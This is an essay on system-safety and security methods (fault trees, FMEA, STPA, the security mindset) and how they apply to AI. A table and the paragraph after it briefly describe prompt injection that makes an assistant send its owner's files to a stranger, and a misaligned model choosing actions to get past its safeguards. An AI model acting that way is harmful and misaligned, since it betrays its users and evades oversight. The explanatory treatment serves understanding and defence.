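# Systems Safety and the Security Mindset Applied to AI: Components, Adversaries and Their Capabilities

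## Hazards, adversaries and the difference between safety and security

System safety is the engineering discipline that studies how a whole system, including its machinery, software, operators and rules, can hurt people or destroy things, and how to design it so that it doesn't. Security engineering deals with people who try to make a system fail. Its practitioners talk of a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways to break a system and removing the assumptions its safety depends on. Both disciplines are decades older than today's AI, and researchers now borrow from both when they ask whether an advanced AI system is fit to use. They can easily go wrong in doing so, partly because the two fields use the same words for different things.

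A motorised garage door can introduce the vocabulary. It has a panel, a motor, a control unit and a hand-held remote. A light beam crosses the opening near the floor. If something blocks the beam while the door is closing, the control unit reverses the motor. It does the same if a force sensor detects that the door has met resistance.

The first decision is where to draw the system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the American nuclear regulator, used a household telephone to show that the boundary depends on the question. If the bell is too quiet, the system is little more than the instrument on the desk, but if there is static on the line, the boundary has to extend towards the pole and the exchange. They also set an inner limit, the smallest parts that the analyst will consider. For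 a garage door that grinds, the system need only include the motor and the rails, but for a door that might come down on a child, it has to include the parent holding the remote and the installer who aligned the beam. All of these are components, since a component is any part inside the boundary whose behaviour affects safety, including people, procedures and organisations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write as outsiders to AI who have spent their careers on critical software, and they count a boundary that includes only the equipment, or only the algorithm, among the causes of failure in complex systems.

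A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system have declared unacceptable. Two obvious losses for the garage door are that it injures somebody and that a thief empties the garage. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. One hazard is the door moving down while something is in its path. This usually does little harm, because the thing in the path is a cardboard box or an adult who steps back.

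The two are separated according to what engineers can control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear plant, where deaths depend on a release of radioactive material, how close the nearest city is and which way the wind blows. Engineers can do something about the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard. By the same reasoning, some tempting entries don't belong on the list of hazards for the door. "Sensor failure" names one part and is a possible cause of a hazard. "Door in motion" describes what the door is meant to do. "Door in an unsafe position" is circular, because a list of hazards is supposed to spell out what "unsafe" means.

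Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent that hazard. For example, the door must not move down while something is in its path. Leveson and Thomas also allow constraints that apply after the first has been violated, such as "if the closing door touches something, it must reverse".

In security, an adversary is an agent whose choices aim at an outcome that the system ought to prevent, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can exploit. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) combines these with an asset, the thing worth protecting. For a garage door, the asset might be a set of tools, the adversary a burglar, and the vulnerability a remote that sends the same unprotected radio code every time. The light beam is also a vulnerability, because a burglar can wait until the owner drives off and poke a broom handle through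 the beam as the door comes down, which makes the door go back up.

### Harm outward, harm inward, and harm on purpose

Bloomfield and Rushby give the classical distinction that safety concerns harm the system does to its environment, while security concerns harm the environment does to the system. Vesely and colleagues had defined a system's outputs as its effects on the environment and its inputs as the environment's effects on it. In these terms, a safety engineer worries about the outputs and a security engineer about the inputs.

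Lin and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by intent, using safety for unintended harm and security for deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with two ways of protecting a message.

Suppose a garage remote sends three digits, and 417 means "close". Radio noise can change a digit, so the remote adds a fourth, called a checksum, which is the last digit of the sum of the first three. Since 4 + 1 + 7 = 12, it sends 4172. If noise turns the 1 into a 5, the door receives 4572. It ignores the message because 4 + 5 + 7 = 16, so the checksum should be 6, not 2. Real checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), use better arithmetic and let fewer errors through. But the rule is public, so if 457 means "open", a burglar can calculate the checksum and send 4576, and the door will accept it.

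A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key *k*, shared by the remote and the door. The checksum depends only on the message *m*, so S = CRC(*m*), while the authentication code depends on both the message and the key, so S = MAC(*m*, *k*). A burglar who knows the method perfectly but lacks *k* has no practical way to find the digits that go with 457. He can still record a genuine "open" and play it back tomorrow, so a careful designer also puts a counter in the message. Both safeguards add a few digits for the door to check, but the checksum assumes that errors come from random noise, while the MAC allows for a forger who chooses the change he wants and tries to make the digits match.

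Classifying a harm by its direction usually gives the same answer as classifying it by intent, but not always. If lightning burns out a garage door's motor, the harm comes from the environment but is unintentional. If a teenager shuts the door on his brother as a joke, the system harms someone outside it, and the harm is deliberate. Such cases hardly matter for garage doors, but they arise constantly with AI systems.

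| Case | Sorted by direction of harm | Sorted by intent |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice and a patient follows it | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Security | Security |
| A user talks a chatbot into helping with a crime | Safety | Security |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page; an AI assistant reads the page and sends its owner's files to a stranger | Security, then safety | Security |
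| A model pursues a goal its developers never meant it to have | Safety | Safety, as far as the humans' intentions go |

The categories overlap in prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack, because the same text is both an attack on the system and the cause of the system's own harmful act. Lin and colleagues find that security breaches can cause safety failures, as when an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it, and that safety flaws can open the way to attacks, as when a model is too trusting of what it reads. Misaligned objectives, in the last row of the table, are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues put them under safety because no person intended the harm, but a model that chose its actions to get past its safeguards would be doing what an adversary does, from inside the system boundary.

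The boundary is also hard to place. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that hazards lie in the environment, and that this is why the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own. A general-purpose AI model goes into many products, and its developer often doesn't know what environments it will operate in.

Many people in AI use "safety" to cover security as well. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which deals with AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, defines safety as the umbrella property, covering both accidental and adversarial harm, and security as the protection of the system and its assets against attack. Under these definitions, prompt injection is a security failure that causes a safety harm. Confusion over the two words is much older than these systems. *The SEMA referential framework*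 (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) found that the meanings of both terms varied considerably between contexts, which caused real trouble for the protection of critical infrastructure, where several engineering professions have to work together. Spiekermann points out that German has only *Sicherheit* for the two ideas, and Spanish only *seguridad*.

Using "safety" as an umbrella term probably does little damage as long as nobody chooses a safeguard by its label. If a developer tests a content filter on ordinary conversations and finds that it works, that is evidence that the filter handles accidents, as a checksum does. It doesn't show how well the filter would work against someone trying to get around it.

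### Working down from the loss and up from the parts

However one sorts the harms, the path from cause to loss is much the same. *Railway Safety and Security* (Schnieder, Schnieder and Stander, 2017) describes the standard vocabulary of each field using Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and the events that lead from one to the next, and shows that the two chains of causation have the same structure. That gives some reason to hope that methods for tracing accidents will also work for tracing attacks. Safety engineers have two standard methods for connecting a loss with faults in particular components, one starting from the loss and the other from the faults.

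A fault tree traces a loss back to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, lists its immediate causes below it, then does the same for each cause. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, tells analysts to take small steps. If no water comes from a tap, the analyst should first list the immediate causes, which are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it, and work down from those rather than jump to a failure at the water company. "Gates" connect each event to the causes below it. An AND gate means the event requires all of those causes, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

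For the garage door, a small tree looks like this:

- **The closing door pins a person** (AND: all three of the following)
  - The door is moving down (D)
  - A person is in its path (P)
  - The door does not reverse (AND: both of the following)
    - The light beam brings about no reversal (OR: either of the following)
      - The beam's receiver sticks at "clear" (B)
      - The control unit ignores its sensors (C)
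    - The force sensor brings about no reversal (OR: either of the following)
      - The force sensor registers nothing (F)
      - The control unit ignores its sensors (C)

The same fault, C, appears in both branches. The bottom half of the tree is (B or C) and (F or C), which simplifies to C or (B and F). So the smallest sets of events that bring about the accident, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are {D, P, C} and {D, P, B, F}. Doors close and people walk under them in any household, so D and P offer little protection. The accident therefore depends mainly on whether the control unit fails or both sensors fail. The second sensor adds less protection than its buyer may think, because both sensors report to the same control unit. The analyst can learn this from the structure of the tree before anybody assigns probabilities.

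Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the parts to the system. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail, works out what each failure would do to the system, and records the results in a table.

| Part | Way of failing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Beam receiver | Sticks at "clear" | No reversal before contact; the force sensor still protects |
| Beam receiver | Sticks at "blocked" | The door won't close |
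| Force sensor | Registers nothing | No reversal on contact; the beam still protects |
| Control unit | Ignores its sensors | The door can pin a person |
| Remote | Button jams | The door moves when nobody has asked it to |

The table's strength is its breadth. A fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event, so the tree above omits a receiver that sticks at "blocked". The table includes that failure, which an engineer concerned with injuries would pass over but which leaves the garage open. The table's weakness is that it considers failures one at a time. The failures in the first and third rows each look tolerable, but together they form the second cut set. Stamatelatos and colleagues note this limit and recommend analysis in both directions to get a complete set of accident sequences. They also warn that the tables go wrong in practice when a team mistakes filling in the form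 for thinking about the system.

Leveson and Thomas call both methods "failure-based", and their main objection is that each method assumes an accident starts with something failing. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish a failure from a fault, which is a broader category. In one of their examples, a leaf of a drawbridge lifts without warning because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge has not failed, since it is supposed to lift on command, but the event is still a fault and belongs in the tree. A fault tree can therefore include human error and mistimed orders. It still needs some entry that counts as a thing gone wrong, whereas Leveson's own method, STPA, is meant for accidents in which every part met its specification.

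Two sensors seldom fail in the same week by chance, which is why the pair "B and F" in the tree is reassuring. But an adversary who wants the door to hurt its owner, and who has ten minutes alone with it, can disable both in one visit. How much that should worry the owner depends on who might attack and what they can do, and neither the tree nor the table includes this information. Security specialists grade attackers by their resources because a passer-by with a broom handle and a patient thief with radio equipment can do very different kinds of damage. Before trusting either method, an analyst therefore needs to know what the system's parts are, who might attack them, and what those attackers are capable of.

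## How harm arises when every component works as designed

A system can do harm even when nobody attacks it and nothing in it breaks. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) retells an accident of this kind that the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982.

A computer controlled a batch reactor at a chemical plant in England. It let catalyst into the reactor, where the reaction gave off heat, and it set the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. Its specification required it to leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm if a sensor signalled a fault in the plant. One day it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, and it did both. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve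 lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The gearbox may well have needed oil, but that doesn't overheat a reactor. The computer followed its specification, and the relief valve opened under pressure, as it should. The trouble came from the rule. Whoever wrote it presumably believed that making no changes is the safe response when something goes wrong, which would usually have been true.

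### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a theory of safety around accidents like this one. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she argues that engineers routinely confuse safety with reliability. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. The reactor's computer met its requirements, so by this definition it was reliable and did not fail. Installing three such computers and acting on their majority vote would not have prevented the accident, because all three would have left the water low.

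The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, has the same form. Unfolding the landing legs during descent normally produced stray signals in the leg sensors. The software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the sensors indicated a landing. Its engineers had set the program to start early to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It treated the stray signals as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface, according to Leveson and Thomas. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, to distinguish it from an accident that begins with a broken part.

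Reliable parts are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A garage-door receiver that sticks at "blocked" is useless as a sensor, but the door stays up and nobody gets pinned. Engineers call a design fail-safe if its failures lead to a harmless state. Leveson's other example is the human operator who ignores the written procedure. Such an operator is unreliable by definition, yet operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that didn't fit the circumstances. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, following the instructions contributed to the accident. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

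How engineers define a component failure affects where they look for problems. A sceptic could reply that Leveson wins this argument by definition, because the reactor's specification was plainly faulty, and if a specification counts as a part, then a part did fail. That is fair as a point about wording, and Stamatelatos and colleagues would presumably allow the frozen water valve into a fault tree, as they do the drawbridge that lifts at the wrong moment. But Leveson and Stephanopoulos complain that many real fault trees contain a box reading "Software Fails", with no indication of what the software might do or when that would be dangerous. An engineer who accepts that description will probably test the program against its specification, a test the reactor's program would have passed.

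Leveson instead treats safety as an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact. Leveson and Stephanopoulos point out that nobody can judge whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it belongs to. A valve that takes a minute to open may be fine for filling a storage tank but far too slow for cooling a reactor.

### Safety as a matter of control

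If harm comes from the way parts act on each other, preventing it means controlling how they act. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is based on this idea. In STAMP, harm follows when nothing enforces a safety constraint, whether or not a part has failed. A broken part is only one of several reasons a constraint might go unenforced.

The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, directs a process through commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about the results. It interprets the feedback and chooses its next command using a process model, which is its understanding of the current state of the process, how that state can change, and what each command will do. A human operator's process model is a set of beliefs, while a computer's consists of stored values and the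 assumptions its programmers built in.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos list four conditions for effective control, which date from early cybernetics. A controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to find out its current state. The reactor's computer could affect the process, since it operated the water valve, but its goal and model were inadequate. Its goal didn't include matching the water to the catalyst during a fault, and its rule for faults didn't account for the heat still to come. Better sensors wouldn't have helped, because the rule didn't use their readings.

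In other accidents, operators lack the feedback they need. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in 2005, one tower had no sensors above the maximum permitted liquid level. Once the liquid rose past that level, the operators could not tell how dangerous the situation had become. Leveson and Stephanopoulos consider this a flaw in the system's design, although investigators often blame the operator in such cases.

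The same loop repeats at higher levels. Managers control operators through procedures, budgets and staffing, and they get reports in return. Regulators control companies through rules and inspections. A decision high up can disable many safeguards lower down, as happened at the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which released toxic gas in 1984. The vent scrubber, the flare tower, the water spouts, the refrigeration system and the alarms were all out of action at the time. Under financial pressure, the plant had cut maintenance, turned off the refrigeration and hired less qualified staff. An audit had noted many of these problems two years earlier. If the five safeguards had failed independently, and each had been out of action one day in a hundred, all five would have been out together on one day in ten billion. Engineers call failures that share a cause common-cause failures, and a model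 that starts from individual failures can easily miss them.

### Taking the reactor through STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure for finding missing constraints before they lead to an accident. Its four steps are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and write the loss scenarios. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2016 slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* use the same English reactor to teach the procedure.

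**Losses and hazards.** For the reactor, the losses might be injury, pollution outside the plant, and damage to the plant itself. Two hazards cover most of the ways these losses could happen: the reactor exceeds its safe temperature, or the plant releases its chemicals. As with the garage door, the list leaves out problems with single parts, such as low oil in the gearbox, and conditions of normal operation, such as catalyst in the reactor. The first hazard gives the constraint that the reactor must stay below its safe temperature. As a backup, if the reactor gets too hot, something must detect this and cool it before the relief valve lifts. The analyst notes which losses each hazard could lead to, so that anyone can later trace a finding back to its reason. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail only later.

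**Control structure.** The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls which process. A simple version for the reactor, written out as a table, would be:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | Operator | Sets procedures, staffing and maintenance | Shift reports, accident reports |
| Operator | Computer | Starts and stops the process | Display, alarms |
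| Computer | Water valve and catalyst valve | Opens and closes each valve | Valve positions, temperature, fault signals |

The MIT slides stop at the operator, but Bhopal is a good reason to add the manager. The diagram shows functions rather than pipes or wiring, so an analyst can draw it before anyone chooses the equipment. Leveson and Thomas consider this a main advantage of the method because changing a design is cheap while it is still on paper.

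**Unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the analyst asks when it would lead to a hazard. There are four types:

- The controller doesn't give the action when safety requires it.
- The controller gives the action when doing so is dangerous.
- The controller gives a safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the action too soon or continues it too long.

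The entries below come from the MIT slides. The number of seconds, X, depends on the chemistry.

| Control action by the computer | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | Water valve stays shut while the catalyst valve is open | – | Water valve opens more than X seconds after the catalyst valve | Computer stops opening the valve before it is fully open |
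| Close water valve | – | Water valve closes while the catalyst valve is open | Water valve closes before the catalyst valve | – |
| Open catalyst valve | – | Catalyst valve opens while the water valve is shut | Catalyst valve opens more than X seconds before the water valve | – |
| Close catalyst valve | Catalyst valve stays open while the water valve is shut | – | Catalyst valve closes more than X seconds after the water valve | Computer stops closing the valve before it is fully shut |

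The accident belongs in the top right cell, because the computer began to open the water valve and stopped too soon. An analyst can fill in that cell by asking what would happen if the valve stopped opening halfway, without knowing anything about gearboxes or alarms.

Each entry becomes a constraint on the controller. For example, the computer must open the water valve within X seconds of opening the catalyst valve. Most of the entries refer to whether the catalyst valve is open, but the heat comes from catalyst already inside the reactor, which can keep reacting after the valve shuts. A computer could therefore follow the rule "never close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open" and still cut off the water too early. A better constraint would refer to the catalyst in the reactor, or directly to the heat.

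The slides also give a more rigorous way to fill in the table, which is to consider every combination of the variables in the process model. One action to check is leaving the water valve where it is, as the specification ordered. Suppose there are three yes-or-no variables: whether there is catalyst in the reactor, whether enough water is flowing, and whether a fault signal is on. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. Leaving the valve alone is dangerous if there is catalyst and too little water, which happens in two of the eight, one with a fault signal and one without. The specification's rule applied to the four situations with a fault signal and was harmless in three of them, so it's easy to see how a reviewer could have approved it.

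**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain how an unsafe control action might come about, or how a safe one might have no effect. The analyst goes round the loop and considers what could be wrong with the decision rule, the process model, the valve, the sensor, the feedback and any other controller involved. Four scenarios for the reactor show the range:

- *Frozen valve.* The computer has added catalyst and begun to raise the flow of water. A sensor correctly signals low oil. The computer follows its rule for faults and stops opening the water valve, and the reactor overheats. No part has failed.
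- *Distracted operator.* The operator hears the alarm, reads that the oil is low, and goes to deal with the gearbox. He assumes the computer is still cooling the reactor, as it does every other day, because nothing on the display tells him otherwise. No part has failed here either, but the operator has a wrong model of the computer.
- *Stuck valve.* The computer orders the water valve to open, and the valve sticks. The feedback shows only that the valve has power, so the computer records it as open and lets in the catalyst. Leveson and Stephanopoulos report that a display at Three Mile Island misled operators in just this way, since it showed whether a valve had power and not whether it was open.
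- *Shared water.* The water valve opens fully, but another part of the plant is drawing on the same supply and the pressure is too low. The command was safe and the valve obeyed it, yet the reactor still overheats.

The scenarios call for different remedies. A flow meter would deal with the stuck valve and reveal the shared water. The distracted operator needs a display showing that the computer has frozen its controls. For the frozen valve, the designers could make the computer finish opening the water valve before it freezes its controls, or prevent it from adding catalyst until the water is fully on. The second option is probably better, because freezing the controls would then be safe at any later moment, as long as the water supply held out.

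An analyst working from a table of component failures would find the stuck valve but probably miss the other three. The steps don't depend on why a command is wrong, so the analysis would apply equally to a saboteur who forged the low-oil signal.

### Do analysts find more with STPA?

The reactor is a good illustration of STPA but poor evidence for it, because anyone who knows how the accident happened can find the right cell in the table. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older analyses had found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure. They add that STPA took much less time and money. Their handbook gives no references for these claims and instead refers readers to workshop presentations.

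Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three methods, fault trees, FMEA and STPA, in an experiment at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly assigned 21 students to three groups of seven. Each group analysed three systems: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The groups used a different method for each system and rotated the methods so that each was applied once to every system, which produced nine reports, three for each method. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

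| Average over three reports | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of all reported requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Coverage: share of the types of requirement | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

The STPA groups did best on both measures of what they found. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner judged the difference in effectiveness statistically significant (p = 0.021 against FMEA and p = 0.001 against fault trees). STPA also took significantly longer than either of the other methods. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

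These results favour STPA, but the measures have problems. The three recall figures add up to exactly 100%. The sum would be higher if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. The total therefore probably includes duplicates, since it is hard to believe that no two groups ever wrote down the same requirement for the same system. If so, "recall" is just each method's share of everything the students wrote, and a group could raise its score by writing more. Coverage is less open to this objection, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types of requirement partly from Leveson's list of control flaws, which should favour STPA because it tells analysts to look for those flaws.

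The time figures are also hard to interpret. The STPA groups used an average of 116 minutes in a 120-minute session, so they might have continued if they had been given more time. However, they gained slightly more recall per minute (0.38 percentage points) than the FMEA groups (0.35), and clearly more than the fault-tree groups (0.26). The experiment gives some reason to think that beginners write down more, and more varied, requirements with STPA, but three student reports per method are weak evidence about professionals.

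In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got a much more even result. They examined a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another, who had experience with safety-critical systems, then applied FMEA without looking at those results and found 21. Both found the same 13 hazards, while nine were found only with STPA and eight only with FMEA. The researchers estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

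The eight hazards missing from the STPA list are hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA catches everything the older methods do. Leveson and Thomas argue from theory that chains of failures are a special case of STAMP, so a method built on STAMP can include everything a failure-based method would find. In practice, an analyst using the method may still miss some of those hazards. For instance, the FMEA table included an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. The STPA table, which the analyst had organised around 14 signals inside the car, omitted this attacker, although he would fit easily into a scenario about a false signal.

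Counting hazards may also hide a difference in quality. Many of the causes in the FMEA table are just software defects in various functions, which is not much better than the "Software Fails" box. The STPA list has some vague entries too, such as an "incomplete process model", but this one at least points the designer to the information the controller needs. The STPA analyst may also have had the harder task, since Sulaman and colleagues describe him as having limited experience in the field, five years at most. With one analyst per method, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

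Comparisons on real projects have favoured STPA more. Sulaman and colleagues summarise one on a Japanese unmanned cargo craft for the International Space Station, where STPA found the causes in the existing fault trees and others involving software and system integration. In another, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean, STPA led analysts to 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official documents. Kim's slides on using STPA for undersea equipment describe an analysis of the American missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analysis. In three months, two people found so many flaws that deployment was delayed six months for repairs.

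Such cases show that STPA has found serious problems that earlier analyses missed. They can't show how much of this is due to the method, because new people taking a second look would have found something with any method. Sulaman and colleagues also complain that the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA came from people who had invented STPA or helped develop it. Their own study was partly an attempt to remedy this, and in it STPA's advantage nearly disappeared. *An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial to which Leveson contributed, defends STPA by pointing out that hardly anyone has scientifically evaluated the older methods either. That is a good answer to an engineer who regards fault trees as proven, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for STPA.

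A blind test would be more convincing, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation for the electricity industry, ran one. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, lists it as a trial of several methods on a high-pressure coolant injection system, to see which could identify an accident. Leveson and Thomas write that in some comparisons where the analysts didn't know an accident had happened, only STPA led to its cause. They don't name the institute's trial, but it fits that description. The institute concluded more cautiously that no single method could deal with all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants, and suggested combining two established ones.

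### Variation, ranking and labour

Even if STPA helps analysts find more, a company needs to know whether another team would find the same things. Neither Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nor Sulaman and colleagues had two teams apply STPA to the same system, so their results don't show whether this would happen. Results probably vary, because they depend heavily on the contexts the analyst thinks of. An analyst who writes "while the catalyst valve is open" will get different constraints from one who writes "while there is catalyst in the reactor". Supporters can fairly reply that the disagreement would at least be visible, since a reviewer can dispute a particular cell. In March 2025, SAE International, which publishes engineering standards for the aerospace and vehicle industries, issued a standard for STPA, J3307. A common procedure should reduce some of the variation, but analysts will still have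 to think of the contexts themselves.

Another complaint is that STPA produces a long list with no indication of what to fix first. The version of FMEA that Sulaman and colleagues used scores each entry from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to set its priority. Leveson and Thomas reply that each STPA result traces back to a loss, so the results can be ranked by which losses the people responsible consider most important. This helps with severity but doesn't separate a likely route to a fatal accident from an unlikely one. Leveson is unlikely to see this as a defect, because she distrusts probabilities for software and human behaviour.

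The FMEA scores give her some support. An attacker posing as a measuring device scored 5 for severity, 1 for probability and 3 for detection. Multiplied together, these give 15, the lowest priority in the table, below a warning display that fails to light up (18). Sulaman and colleagues themselves call the number misleading in such cases. It is low almost entirely because they guessed that the attack is very improbable, and a guess about someone's intentions can quickly become outdated. The ranking is useful, but multiplying rough guesses makes it look more precise than it is.

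A more practical worry is how much work STPA takes. The simple table for the reactor has 16 cells, but the rigorous version doubles in size with every yes-or-no variable added. Three variables give eight situations for each control action, and ten give 1,024. Software can generate the combinations, and the *Primer* has a chapter on automating the process, but someone still has to decide which combinations are dangerous. Supporters say STPA saves work elsewhere. An FMEA analyst has to consider every way every part can fail, including harmless ways, while an STPA analyst starts from the hazards and can stop refining a cause once there is a good enough remedy. That is plausible for a system with thousands of parts. The two comparisons that recorded time found STPA either slower than the older methods or about equal, but they involved small systems, where there was little work to save.

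Because the methods have different weaknesses, it makes sense to use more than one. According to a document on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, STPA can be more effective than the traditional methods for hazards with systemic causes. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories followed the electricity institute's suggestion and combined STPA with fault trees. For the English reactor, an analyst could use STPA to discover that a low-oil signal can freeze the water valve, then add that event to a fault tree to see what else would have to happen before anyone got hurt.

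## The security mindset: looking for failure and removing assumptions

A security engineer at the English chemical plant would probably ask who could send the low-oil signal on purpose. This question comes naturally to people with the security mindset. Three short essays, two from 2008 and one from 2017, describe the mindset well, though they don't describe quite the same thing.

### Ants, e-mail and harmless failures

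In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer's address so that the company could post some. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

Schneier writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He describes a computer security student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her surname. Most customers would be glad of the convenience, but someone with the security mindset wonders whether they could collect a stranger's car the same way. The mindset consists of noticing and questioning the weakness. Whether the dealer should change anything depends on matters such as liability and insurance, which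 Schneier regards as specialist knowledge.

He suspects this is harder to teach than any technical subject. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) cautiously defines the mindset as a way of thinking that some security professionals believe gives them an advantage in their work. The caution is sensible, because professionals could be wrong about having that advantage.

In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten discusses failures like the tube of ants, where an adversary can make something odd happen but can't directly hurt anyone. Felten thinks designers should get rid of these "harmless" failures anyway, because a clever adversary can often combine several into something dangerous.

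Felten's example is the e-mail address donotreply@donotreply.com. Companies put it on automatic messages, such as notices of delayed flights, to discourage replies. They didn't own donotreply.com and presumably thought any reply would vanish. Then a man registered the domain and began to receive the replies. These included "bounces", automatic notices that a message wasn't delivered, and some contained the original text, with bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out what mail might go to the address and seeing that some of it was sensitive. It could also have decided that sending mail to a stranger's domain was a bad idea, without working out what the mail might contain. Felten prefers the second approach because it doesn't depend on anybody being clever.

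OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, offers a better example of small failures adding up than the e-mail case, which involved a single failure that was never harmless. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), a report from Anthropic, describes how one of the company's AI models found two old flaws in the way OpenBSD handles network traffic. One was a missing check on a number, which normally made no difference. The other was in code that looked unreachable because it could run only if a number was both below one limit and above another. But the missing check let in numbers so extreme that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around, and both conditions came out true. Together, the flaws let a remote attacker crash the machine, a weakness that had been there for 27 years.

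### Random tests and directed searches

Flaws can last that long because ordinary use and testing almost never reach them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, shows how extreme this can be in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works on making advanced AI safe.

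A program that accepts one kilobyte of input (8,000 bits) has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, yet the chance that a random input is one of them is only about 10⁻²³⁰⁸. A tester who had tried a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶, and the chance of having found a bad one would be below 10⁻²²⁸¹.

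An adversary who understands a program may need only an afternoon to find an input that makes it fail. A combination lock with ten dials shows why. It has 10¹⁰ settings, so a thief who tries them at random will need billions of attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 100 attempts. If he has seen the maker's records, he needs only one. The number of wrong settings is the same in all three cases, but in the last two the thief uses what he knows to choose which settings to try. A directed search doesn't always succeed. If the dials don't click and the records are secret, even a clever thief can do no better than guess at random, and much of cryptography consists of designing systems that give attackers no such clues.

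Average-case testing, which checks how a program behaves on typical inputs, is therefore weak evidence that the program is safe from an adversary. If a billion random inputs produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three inputs in a billion cause one. Customers whose inputs resemble the tests will rarely see a failure. But three billionths of 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs could still include more than 10²³⁹⁹ that cause failures, and an adversary needs to find only one of them.

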